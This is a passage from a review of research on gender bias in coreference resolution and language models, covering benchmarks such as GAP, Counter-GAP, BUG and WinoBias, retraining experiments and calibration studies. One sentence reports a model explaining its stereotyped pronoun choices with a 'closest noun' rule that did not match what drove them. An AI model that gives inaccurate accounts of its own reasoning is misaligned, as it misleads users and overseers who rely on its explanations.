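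GAP has equal numbers of passages with feminine and masculine pronouns, but the feminine half is harder. In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) marked every personal name in the 2,000 test passages. Feminine passages contain 6.30 names on average and masculine ones 5.55. The correct name is also further from the pronoun in feminine passages, where it is on average the 2.32nd nearest name, compared with the 1.86th nearest in masculine ones.

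They also replaced F1 with accuracy. GAP's scorer checks only the two marked names, so it penalizes a program more for wrongly picking the other marked name than for picking an unmarked one, though both answers are equally wrong. Measured by accuracy, the random guesser scores 0.849.

The size of that figure makes sense, because a guesser facing *n* names is right 1/*n* of the time. The average name counts therefore predict a ratio of roughly 5.55/6.30, or 0.88, though the exact value depends on the whole spread of passages. Other rules that ignore gender give more skewed ratios. Always choosing the nearest name gives 0.776, which looks like serious bias against women, while always choosing the third-nearest gives 1.347, which looks like the same problem for men.

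One remedy would be to swap the genders in each passage, but Wikipedia is full of real people and biological facts, and the swapped text would contain men giving birth and historical figures of the wrong sex. Discarding passages until the two halves matched would cost more than 30% of the test. Kocijan and colleagues kept all the passages that have a correct name and gave each one a weight instead. The weights must meet four conditions:

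- No weight is negative.
- The weights add up to the number of passages.
- The feminine passages have the same total weight as the masculine ones.
- The same equality holds inside every relevant subgroup, such as all passages with exactly six names, or all passages where the right name is the second nearest.

An invented example shows the effect. A test has 100 masculine passages, 60 with few names and 40 with many, and 100 feminine passages with the proportions reversed. A program gets 80% right when there are few names and 60% right when there are many, whatever the gender. Its accuracy is 72% on masculine passages and 68% on feminine ones, a feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.94. Weighting each passage in the groups of 60 by 0.83 and each passage in the groups of 40 by 1.25 makes every group count as 50 passages. Accuracy is then 70% for both genders, and the ratio is 1.

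Many sets of weights usually satisfy the conditions. Kocijan and colleagues take every pair of passages of the same gender, add up the larger weight in each pair, and choose the set with the smallest sum. This rule discourages giving a few passages very large weights. They prove that it also minimises the largest distortion that the weights could introduce into a program's accuracy for reasons unrelated to names and distance. The problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

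With the weights in place, the random guesser's ratio rises from 0.849 to 1.000. This is mainly a check on the arithmetic, because the guesser's accuracy depends only on the number of names, which the weights equalise. Balancing one property at a time was more informative. Weighting for distance alone raised the random guesser's ratio from 0.849 to 0.899, and weighting for the number of names alone raised the nearest-name rule's ratio from 0.776 to 0.804, so the two imbalances overlap but neither accounts for the other.

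The method gives a few passages a great deal of influence, because passages with very many names are rare and often nearly all of one gender. Nine masculine passages have weights above 4, and one counts as much as 9.72 ordinary passages. Kocijan and colleagues therefore recommend a trimmed version, which drops the most extreme passages and keeps 1,670.

They then rescored 16 real coreference models, and no ratio changed by more than 0.03 under the full set of weights. The ratio for the plain version of BERT fell from 0.86 to 0.85. The ratio for a large SpanBERT model, a relative of BERT that was among the strongest at this task, fell from 0.94 to 0.93. If the extra names had caused the models' apparent bias, correcting for them should have raised the ratios towards 1. Instead, to two decimal places, eight ratios fell, six stayed the same and two rose.

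The flaw in GAP is therefore real, but it does not explain the gaps in these models. Those gaps might come from the pronoun, or from another difference between the passages that nobody has marked, such as their subject matter, since the weights can balance only the properties that researchers have counted.

It is also unclear which differences a fair test should remove. If articles about women do contain more names, people who use the software to read about women get worse answers, and the uncorrected ratio measures the service they receive. The corrected ratio comes closer to measuring how the program treats the pronoun. Kocijan and colleagues point out that feminine passages might contain more words that a program has never seen because its training text neglected women, and correcting for that would erase part of the bias the test is meant to find.

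### Making pairs out of novels

A minimal pair avoids the problem of unequal halves because both halves are the same sentence. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* had already applied a similar method to natural text by switching names. In "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him", "he" refers to Paulo, but if the names are switched, "he" refers to Alex. Stanford's rule-based program never changed its answer after such a switch, so its answers depended on the names rather than the rest of the sentence.

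*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) combined name switching with gender swapping. It used novels, where few characters are real people, so a swap seldom contradicts a known fact. From 1,575 books, the researchers extracted short passages with an ambiguous pronoun, exactly two male names and exactly two female names. They turned each passage into a set of four versions, which they call a quadruple. In one original, Maria suggests to Tom that Julia has taken a fancy to Herbert, and "he" (Tom) tells her to mind her own business. The second version exchanges Tom with Herbert and Maria with Julia, so "he" is now Herbert. The other two versions reverse all the genders, so the pronoun becomes "she" and refers to Maria in one and Julia in the other.

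Three annotators resolved the pronoun in every version. Xie and colleagues kept a quadruple only if the majority answer fell in the same position in all four versions. This left 1,002 quadruples, or 4,008 passages.

These sets expose a weakness in averages. Imagine a program that gives the following results on two quadruples.

| Quadruple | Two "he" versions | Two "she" versions |
|---|---|---|
| First | both right | both wrong |
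| Second | both wrong | both right |

The program is right on half of the "he" passages and half of the "she" passages, so the difference in accuracy is zero, even though gender decided the outcome every time. Xie and colleagues call this bias cancellation.

Their alternative starts by counting how often the program is right on one version and wrong on another. Inconsistency across genders is the share of he–she pairs within a quadruple where this happens. Inconsistency within genders is the same share for pairs that differ only in who has which name. The bias score is

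ΔI = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders

In the example, inconsistency is 100% across genders and 0% within them, so ΔI is 100 points. The subtraction matters because changing a name can easily change a program's output even when the gender stays the same. The large SpanBERT model was inconsistent on 7.53% of pairs across genders and 6.04% of pairs within them. Without the within-gender figure, most of the inconsistency across genders would be mistaken for gender bias.

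In calculating ΔI, a quadruple scores 1 if the model gets both versions right for one gender and both wrong for the other, minus a half if it gets one version right for each gender, and 0 otherwise. The SpanBERT model's ΔI of 1.50 points therefore means that its scores on the 1,002 quadruples add up to about 15. All four models that Xie and colleagues tested had a statistically significant ΔI, and the highest was 4.79 for the smaller BERT model. The choice of measure matters for the larger BERT model, because its accuracy on men and women differed by 0.50 points, which could be chance, while its ΔI of 2.30 was significant.

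The difference in accuracy is the right measure of whether the software serves women worse than men, because gains and losses should offset each other in that comparison. ΔI is a better measure of whether gender affects the answer at all, because the difference in accuracy is misleading when effects cancel out. Neither measure identifies stereotyping, which requires a prediction of which gender the stereotype favours in each sentence, as in WinoBias.

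Xie and colleagues also compared three tests of the large SpanBERT model. It was 5.30 points more accurate for men on GAP, 3.19 points more accurate for women on the original fiction passages, before any swapping, and 1.85 points more accurate for men on the full quadruples. The fiction result comes from about 500 passages of each gender, so on its own it could be chance, but the difference between it and the GAP result is harder to dismiss. With unpaired text, the choice of Wikipedia or novels can change the result by more than the bias the researcher is trying to measure.

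Swapping the genders made the passages artificial, but this does not seem to have confused the models, whose accuracy on original and reversed genders differed by no more than 0.6 points. However, about half of the passages come from old fiction in Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and Xie and colleagues accept that these are a poor guide to contemporary bias.

### BUG

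GAP and Counter-GAP both leave out occupations. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched for natural sentences that resemble those in Winogender and WinoBias. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns, each with slots for an occupation and a pronoun that should refer to it. One pattern matches phrases like "an officer who distinguished himself". They then used a search engine to find matching sentences in Wikipedia, abstracts of medical papers and research on Covid-19. The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences.

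Levy and colleagues used US employment statistics to label 54,009 sentences as stereotypical, 29,877 as anti-stereotypical, and the rest as neutral. About 76% of the pronouns are masculine, which reflects the skew of real text. The team also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences.

Searching by pattern is fast but produces some wrong labels. Human checkers agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample. In "a physician who respects her autonomy", the pattern links "her" to the physician, but the word refers to the patient. In another sentence, the captain of the *Hiei* orders "her" crew to abandon ship, and "her" may well refer to the ship.

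On 1,720 sentences that people had checked, a SpanBERT model scored 10.2 points higher for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones, and 6.0 points higher for stereotypical sentences than for anti-stereotypical ones. Three machine translation systems, tested from English into eight languages, showed both tendencies in every language, with stereotype gaps of 12.4 to 24.3 points. These results are evidence against the view that stereotyped errors are a product of invented sentences.

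The size of the coreference gap is less certain. Levy and colleagues checked for one of GAP's flaws and found that occupation and pronoun are about equally far apart in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (6.4 and 6.3 words). They do not report the same check for masculine and feminine sentences, so the 10.2-point gap could still reflect unequal halves.

Part of that gap may also show up in the stereotype figure. BUG contains twice as many typically male jobs as typically female ones, so a feminine pronoun is more likely to appear in an anti-stereotypical sentence. If, say, 15% of stereotypical sentences and 40% of anti-stereotypical ones had feminine pronouns, a program that scored 10.2 points lower on feminine pronouns in both groups would show a "stereotype" gap of about 2.5 points without using any stereotype. The balanced subset would remove this problem, but the SpanBERT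 scores do not come from it.

Levy and colleagues note that 6.0 points is smaller than the 13.5 Zhao and colleagues found for their neural program on Type 2 sentences, and suggest that the newer program's greater size may be the reason. The difference in text could just as well be the reason, since the program and the sentences both changed and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What control and realism each cost

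In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same six language models on WinoBias, Winogender, GAP and BUG before trying to reduce their bias. GPT-4o had a gap of 40.4 on WinoBias, 10.1 on BUG and 0.6 on GAP. These figures are not on the same scale, since the WinoBias figure compares accuracy under the two stereotype conditions and the others compare masculine with feminine pronouns, but the models' rankings can still be compared. Llama2-Alpaca, the weakest of the six on a general knowledge exam, had the smallest gap on WinoBias (7.8) and the largest on GAP (5.5). Across all six models, the rank correlation between WinoBias and GAP is −0.77. Six models are too few to rule out chance, but these results give no sign that one test could replace the other.

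Stereotyping and unequal accuracy are different constructs, so this is not necessarily a failure of convergent validity. The disagreement between GAP and BUG is more troubling, because Qiu and colleagues use both to compare masculine with feminine pronouns in natural text. All six models had gaps between 9.0 and 11.8 on BUG, close to the 10.2 that Levy and colleagues found for a much older program. The sentences are the most likely reason that such different models have nearly the same gap. The feminine half of BUG may be harder, or may contain more wrong labels like those in the physician and ship examples.

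Researchers who write their own test sentences know what caused a difference in the answers but have to guess how often it matters in practice. Sentences collected from real writing are more varied, but they also carry every difference between how people write about women and about men. Counter-GAP recovers much of the control, but only for text that still makes sense when the genders are swapped, which excludes most of an encyclopedia and probably most news.

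Tests built from natural sentences aren't representative samples of natural text either. GAP balanced a nine-to-one gender ratio, BUG includes only sentences that match one of 14 patterns, and *Counter-GAP* required exactly four names. Selection can also make a test much harder than everyday text. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) assembled 95 real documents rich in gender-related phenomena, and the best of four programs scored 34 F1 on them.

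Of the tests described here, only the reversed OntoNotes text keeps pronouns at their natural rate, and it covers only the kinds of writing in OntoNotes. To estimate how many errors a stereotype causes in reference letters, someone would have to sample reference letters, count the pronouns whose resolution a stereotype could change, and build the pairs from those sentences.

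## Experiments on skewed training data as a cause

Researchers often trace a program's stereotypes to the text it learned from. Zhao and colleagues trained their programs on OntoNotes, where over 80% of the entities that gendered pronouns refer to are male. Mentions of men are also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. If men outnumber women four to one and have titles twice as often, the text contains about eight men with job titles for every woman with one. Researchers can test whether this imbalance causes the bias by changing the text and retraining the program.

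### Two kinds of skew

Fewer than 20% of the gendered pronouns in OntoNotes' training portion are feminine, according to Webster and colleagues, compared with 27% to 33% in three older collections of Winograd-style puzzles. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted 5.3 million masculine and 1.6 million feminine pronouns (23% feminine) in the One Billion Word Benchmark.

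*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) found that female terms made up 33% of all gendered terms in a 100-million-word collection that includes speech to children, and 42% in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, which consisted of Wikipedia articles and books. By contrast, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found 7.7% more female than male words in the example conversations that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune its language model OLMo 3, but most mentions of the 15 occupations studied were male.

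The 2019 study also counted how often pronouns occur together with the 40 WinoBias occupations.

| | Masculine pronouns | Feminine pronouns | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mostly male occupations | 170,000 | 33,000 | 5.2 |
| With mostly female occupations | 81,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| In the whole text | 5,300,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.3 |

Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in the training text, even around mostly female occupations, though by a smaller margin there. A program that learned the raw counts would link almost anyone with a job to "he". One that learned how each occupation departs from the average would follow stereotypes, linking carpenters with "he" and nurses with "she". Training on the same text could therefore produce a general preference for men, occupational stereotypes, or both.

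The shortage of job titles for women in OntoNotes does not appear in these counts. About 4.7% of the masculine pronouns and 4.3% of the feminine pronouns occur with one of the 40 occupations.

### From 38.5% to zero

Rudinger and colleagues compare how often managers are female in the workforce, in text, and in the output of the three programs they tested. Women make up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in the web-news list of noun genders are female. None of the three programs linked "she" to the manager in any Winogender sentence.

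The last step happens because a program has to choose one answer. Suppose 60% of the managers in a text are men, and a program must guess a manager's gender with no other information. If it guesses "man" 60% of the time and "woman" 40%, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always guesses "man", it is right in 60%. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours always guessing "man", which turns a 60/40 split in the text into a 100/0 split in the program's answers.

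The same policy would also turn the true figure of 38.5% into zero, so the result would be the same without the drop to 5.18%. The drop matters more when the sentence contains other clues. By the same calculation as for the doctor and the visitor, a program using the employment figure would link "she" to the manager once the rest of the sentence favoured the manager by 1.3 to one, while a program using the web figure would need almost ten to one.

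Rudinger and colleagues call this sequential amplification, because each stage can exaggerate the imbalance from the one before. "Manager" is an extreme example, but its zero is based on only 12 answers, as three programs each answered Winogender's four "she" sentences for that occupation. The word may also be unusual, since web news often covers the managers of sports teams. The general pattern is better supported, because the female share in the web list is well below the share in employment for most occupations.

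### Correlations with employment and text

Across the 60 Winogender occupations, the programs' preference for "she" over "he" rises with the female share in both sets of statistics.

| Correlation with | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female share in web text | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Female share in employment | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The programs were never given employment figures, so any influence from the job market must have reached them through text or through people's choices in building them. The two sets of statistics correlate at 0.67. If employment affected the programs only through the web list, its correlation with their preferences should be roughly 0.67 times the figure in the first row. That gives 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the second row. With 60 occupations, the discrepancy for the neural program could easily be chance.

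This is consistent with programs picking up the imbalance from text, but it does not show which text. The web list, OntoNotes and the word statistics inside a neural program all reflect the same society, so a program that relied on any one of them would correlate with the others. However, the list is a likely direct cause of the rule-based program's bias, because that program does not learn from training text and uses gender from its first stage onwards. A correlation also does not measure the size of an effect, because a program's preferences could follow the statistics closely even if they barely varied.

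### Training on swapped text

Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether skewed training data causes the bias by retraining two of their programs. Crowdworkers marked gendered phrases in part of OntoNotes and rewrote them for the opposite gender, and the researchers turned these edits into swapping rules. They then trained each program on both the original text and a swapped copy. For every male lawyer, the combined text has a female lawyer in an otherwise identical passage, so gender no longer helps predict who has which job, but the other patterns in the text remain.

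Zhao and colleagues made two further changes. They replaced names with codes, as in their reversed version of OntoNotes, because swapping only the pronoun in "John went to his house" would leave a mismatch between name and pronoun. They also altered the outside resources that the programs used. For the statistical program, they gave every noun in the web list equal male and female counts. The neural program represented words as vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They replaced these with vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias.

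The table gives the WinoBias gaps in F1 points on the development sentences, and the neural program's score on OntoNotes.

| Training condition | Neural: Type 1 / Type 2 gap | Neural: OntoNotes F1 | Statistical: Type 1 / Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 / 13.5 | 67.7 | 10.6 / 15.7 |
| Coded names | 21.3 / 16.1 | 66.4 | 9.1 / 13.5 |
| Coded names and altered resources | 7.9 / 0.9 | 66.5 | 0.2 / 3.6 |
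| Coded names and swapped text | 5.9 / 2.8 | 66.2 | 7.7 / 9.6 |
| All three changes | 1.1 / 2.1 | 66.3 | 1.9 / 2.5 |

For the neural program, coding the names took 5.3 points off the Type 1 gap. After that, the new vectors alone removed another 13.4 points, and swapping alone removed 15.4. These add up to more than the 21.3 points that were left, so the effects of the two remedies must overlap. The OntoNotes score fell by only 1.4 points in total, 1.3 of them from coding the names. On the sentences reserved for the final test, the full treatment cut the Type 1 gap from 27.2 to 2.1.

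In the statistical program, by contrast, most of the bias came from the web list and not from the skew in OntoNotes. Balancing the list almost closed the program's Type 1 gap, while swapping genders in the training text reduced it by only 1.4 points. The program's correlation of 0.46 with the web statistics could not have established this without experiments that changed one source at a time.

The neural program's score on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences fell from 76.0 to 63.9, while its score on anti-stereotypical ones rose from 49.4 to 62.8, so the average hardly moved. The program had not become much better at working out who was overwhelmed or who needed help. It had stopped using gender stereotypes as a cue, which had raised its score on the first group and lowered it on the second. This made the program fairer, though it might be less accurate for a user whose texts mostly match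 the stereotypes.

The 2019 study repeated the experiment with a newer neural program that also used ELMo, a system whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. ELMo was trained on the Billion Word text, which has three masculine pronouns for every feminine one. Adding ELMo raised the score on OntoNotes from 67.7 to 72.7 but widened the Type 1 gap from 26.6 to 29.6. Training the coreference program on gender-swapped text cut that gap to 1.0, even though ELMo was unchanged.

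Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed no retraining. They averaged ELMo's vectors for each test sentence with those for a gender-swapped copy, but this still left a Type 1 gap of 11 to 14 points. Averaging was less effective than training the program not to rely on gender.

### Did the remedy remove the bias?

ELMo's vectors still contained information about gender after the coreference program had stopped acting on it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word vectors that researchers had treated specifically to remove gender bias. They examined two treatments, including the method behind the replacement vectors in the WinoBias experiment. Both treatments measure the bias of a word *w* as

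bias(w) = w · (he − she)

where the dot product shows how far the word's vector points towards "he" and away from "she". The method in the WinoBias experiment sets this to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse" but not "mother". By this measure the bias is gone. But "nurse" remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the treatment leaves most distances between ordinary words almost unchanged.

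Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before debiasing, half male-biased and half female-biased, and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. With the first debiasing method, the groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. With the second method, the figure was 85.6%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% with the first method and 96.5% with the second.

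Their conclusion that these methods mostly hide bias is convincing for the vectors, but it does not show that the retrained coreference programs were still biased. A classifier can find information in a vector that another program never uses, and the WinoBias gap did almost disappear. Since the task is to link pronouns to people, it is a real improvement if the answer no longer depends on the pronoun's gender.

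However, the improvement may be narrow. The vector treatment weakens the connection between occupations and words such as "he" and "she", and WinoBias detects bias by changing those same words. A recruitment program could still learn to reject applicants whose CVs contain words typical of women's CVs, even if those words include no pronouns. Gonen and Goldberg think discrimination is more likely to arise this way, and a test that varies only pronouns would miss it.

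The objection that a remedy was fitted to the test is weaker for gender swapping, because Zhao and colleagues derived the swapping rules from OntoNotes, not from their test sentences, and the rules apply to all occupations, not just the 40 in WinoBias. But they tested the method only on WinoBias and OntoNotes. Scores on natural sentences about people's jobs, such as those in BUG, would have been a better check on whether it works beyond those datasets.

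### Sentences without gendered words

If programs learn stereotypes because certain words keep company with "he" or "she", the bias should fade in sentences that contain no such words. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested this with a method called UnStereoEval. They counted how often words occur near each pronoun in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and gave each word *w* the score

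δ(w) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he)

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Subtracting one from the other cancels the word's own frequency and leaves

δ(w) = log [p(w | she) / p(w | he)]

A positive score means that the word makes up a larger share of the words near "she" than of those near "he". In the Billion Word counts, mostly female occupations occur with 2.25% of the feminine pronouns and 1.53% of the masculine ones, so their score is log(2.25/1.53), or about +0.39 with natural logarithms. They therefore count as female words, even though in raw counts "he" occurs with them more than twice as often as "she".

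Belem and colleagues kept only sentences in which no word had a score far from zero. They took some from WinoBias and Winogender and generated the rest, such as "She hung up the telephone," with ChatGPT. They compared the probabilities that 28 language models assigned to the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence, and counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences.

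Removing gendered words made little difference on the shortest generated sentences, where a stricter filter changed no model's score by more than 1.4 percentage points. The effect was larger on Winogender, where one model gained almost 12 points, but that model still treated the genders equally on only 44% of the remaining sentences. Associations between single words and gender therefore cannot fully explain the bias.

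This does not rule out skewed data, because δ does not account for how common each pronoun is overall. Suppose a model learned perfectly from a text with 3.3 times as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones. In a sentence of neutral words, it would assign "he" about 3.3 times the probability of "she", which is above the 1.65 limit and would always count as biased. The filter removes the skew that creates occupational stereotypes but leaves the overall shortage of feminine pronouns. That shortage could help explain why all 28 models preferred the masculine versions of the WinoBias and Winogender sentences.

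The results on the generated sentences are harder to explain. On the set with the shortest sentences, MPT 30B favoured the feminine version 55 percentage points more often than the masculine, while Mixtral favoured the masculine by 49 points. Two Pythia models trained on the same text also went in opposite directions. The one with 1.4 billion parameters favoured the masculine version by 60 points, and the one with 2.8 billion favoured the feminine by 51. A version of the smaller model trained on the same text with duplicates removed favoured the feminine by 55.

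A skew that two models share cannot explain why they disagree. Some of the disagreement may come from the form of the sentences. In at least half of the shortest sentences, the pronoun is the first word, so the score may depend heavily on how a model tends to begin a sentence. The 9% to 41% range is also based on preferences between two acceptable sentences, so it is not an accuracy rate for coreference. Belem and colleagues doubt that the pattern is a simple effect of the training data.

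### Retraining language models

Swapping text in a modern language model's training data is expensive, since the data can include billions of documents. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reduced the cost by changing only a short stretch of training. They used OLMo 2, whose developers had published the training text and versions of the model saved during training. They took an early saved version, edited the text that came next, and continued the training.

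The researchers found WinoBias pairs in which the model got the pro-stereotypical sentence right and the anti-stereotypical one wrong. In every upcoming training document that mentioned one of those occupations, they changed pro-stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. They kept the document order and training settings the same. They trained the model three times on the edited text and compared the results with retraining on the original text. This comparison matters because pairs chosen for their bias would probably show less of it after retraining even without the edits.

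The gap narrowed for both model sizes that Nadkarni and colleagues tested, and for both mostly male and mostly female occupations. This is good causal evidence that pronouns near occupation words affect coreference, even when the pronouns do not refer to the person with that job. It does not show how much of the original bias came from the original skew, because the researchers reversed the stereotyped pairings instead of balancing them. They also say their results indicate that there are other causes.

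Trhlik and colleagues trained small models from scratch, which took about 30 GPU hours instead of the more than 500 needed for a standard BERT model. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, making the training text 59% larger. Because the extra text alone might change a model's behaviour, they also trained a comparison model on the original text plus an equal number of randomly duplicated sentences, a control the 2018 WinoBias experiment lacked. Swapping clearly reduced the bias, while duplication reduced it only slightly.

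Deleting toxic and hateful sentences also reduced the bias, and did so more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. The bias score in these experiments averages two tests of stereotyped sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which cover more than gender and do not involve coreference. The results support the general claim that training text contributes to bias, but they don't show how much balancing that text by gender would narrow a WinoBias gap.

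Later stages of training can also change how often a model writes about women. Gadhia and colleagues asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers of unspecified gender, and used another model to identify the gender in each story. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model. After two more stages, which trained the model on preferred answers and then on tasks with checkable solutions, the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model had written about women in half of its stories, the later versions would have done so in 70% and 76% of theirs.

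The 7.7% surplus of female words in the fine-tuning text is far too small to account for such a shift, and the text's mentions of occupations are mostly male, which would suggest a shift towards men. Training moved the general preference towards women but largely preserved the stereotyped differences between jobs. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Gadhia and colleagues searched only the example conversations for a source, so the later increases may come from the preferred answers or the rewards, whose gender balance they did not measure.

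## Large language models on the paired-sentence tests

Language models do not output links between mentions, so researchers who run Winogender or WinoBias on one have to turn each sentence into a prompt and the output into a score. The score can come from the model's answer or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The same model can look unbiased or strongly biased depending on the method.

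### Different questions about one sentence

One WinoBias sentence is "The lawyer hired the assistant because she needed help with many pending cases." The most direct way to test a language model on it is to ask who needed help, or whom "she" refers to, and mark the answer right if it names the lawyer. A more sensitive method compares the probabilities the model assigns to "lawyer" and "assistant" as answers, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. Other researchers remove the pronoun and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the gap. Either pronoun is correct there, because lawyers can be men or women.

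A hypothetical model gives the lawyer odds of 99 to one based on the rest of the sentence. It also assigns an 80% probability to "he" for a lawyer and to "she" for an assistant. The calculation used earlier for the doctor and the visitor gives these results.

| Question | Result | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed help? | "The lawyer" for both pronouns | None |
| How probable is "lawyer" as the answer? | 99.7% with "he", 96.1% with "she" | Slight |
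| How probable is each pronoun in the gap? | 79% "he", 21% "she" | Strong |

All three rows reflect the same association. A developer could therefore train a model to answer every WinoBias question correctly without changing the pronouns it writes for lawyers.

The position of the pronoun also matters because most language models process text from left to right, so the probability of a pronoun depends only on the words before it. The two paramedic sentences are identical up to the pronoun, and the words that settle who "she" is come afterwards. The model must therefore give "she" the same probability in both sentences, so that probability cannot test coreference. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the whole sentence with a blank in place of the pronoun, or by scoring the complete sentence.

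### From ChatGPT to newer models

In AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on Type 1 questions. GPT-3.5 got 34% of the anti-stereotypical questions and 12% of the pro-stereotypical ones wrong, while GPT-4 got 26% and 8% wrong. GPT-4 was less biased when measured by the difference between the two error rates, which fell from 22 points to 18, but more biased when measured by their ratio, which rose from 2.8 to 3.2. Kapoor and Narayanan required one-word answers, which they say may have amplified the bias because the models could not reply that the sentence was unclear.

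Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, wrote ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift". They made four versions of each by swapping the jobs and the pronouns, so a model that always chose the subject, or always the nurse, would show no effect of gender. They tested four models from 2023, which they did not name. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the typically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the typically male job when it was "he". The models mentioned the ambiguity in only 5% of their first answers, although three of the four usually acknowledged it when asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person.

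When Kotek and colleagues added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the gender of the name at least 97% of the time. Stereotypes determined the answer mainly when nothing else in the sentence settled who the pronoun referred to. The models' explanations were a poor guide to what determined their answers. For one sentence, a model linked "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant, and both times its explanation was that the pronoun referred to the closest noun.

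*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* provides figures for newer models. Its prompts list the two jobs as options A and B and ask which one the pronoun refers to. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, so each sentence was tested five times with the options in each order. The table also includes the 2023 GPT results, which cover only Type 1 sentences, while the other results also cover the easier Type 2 sentences. "8B" means 8 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.

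| Model | Pro (% right) | Anti (% right) | Gap | Anti errors per pro error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88 | 66 | 22 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 74 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

The gaps differ widely between models, but the last column hardly varies. Each sentence offers two options, so an error on an anti-stereotypical sentence always follows the stereotype, and an error on a pro-stereotypical one always goes against it. All seven models made roughly three or four errors that followed the stereotype for each one that went against it. The larger Qwen models made fewer errors of both kinds, in about the same proportion. This looks more like better reading than a weaker stereotype, though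 fewer errors still benefit the people described in the text.

Results can also differ considerably when models have to supply the pronoun. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five open-weight models fill a blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun in the 360 templates of WinoPron, the revised Winogender. Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B leaned towards masculine pronouns, and GPT OSS 20B was close to even. Llama 3.1 8B leaned slightly towards feminine pronouns, even though it has the largest WinoBias gap in the table. GPT OSS 20B was close to even only on average. It still tended to choose feminine pronouns more often for roles that people rated as more feminine, as did every other model except Gemma. Most of these correlations disappeared when the researchers put another sentence before the template.

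### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 80%. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, applied this idea to "he" and "she". They sorted each model's predictions into bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

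If a model's average confidence in one bin is 80% but only 60% of its predictions there are right, that bin has an error of 0.20.

Sabir and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 6 to 9 billion parameters on Winogender and on WinoBias Type 2 sentences with the other person's job removed. Human annotators had marked whether the "he" or "she" version of each sentence fitted the stereotype better, and a model was scored as right if it preferred the same version. High accuracy therefore means close agreement with stereotypes.

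Gemma-2-9B had the worst calibration, with errors of 0.43 on WinoBias and 0.37 on Winogender, and Sabir and colleagues consider it the riskiest. It also agreed with the stereotype labels least often, in 51% of WinoBias sentences, which is close to chance. They found that it leaned towards masculine pronouns in general, much as the later Gemma model did in Kumar and colleagues' study. GPT-J-6B, which they rank among the fairest models, agreed with the stereotype labels 69% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.16.

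Calibration error therefore does not measure how much a model stereotypes. A model that followed every stereotype with complete confidence would have an error of zero, and so would one that always gave "he" and "she" 50% each. When the researchers adjusted GPT-J's probabilities using labelled examples, its calibration improved, but its agreement with the stereotype labels rose from 69.2% to 76.9%. They acknowledge that such adjustments do not reduce bias.

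### Better reward models are no more even-handed

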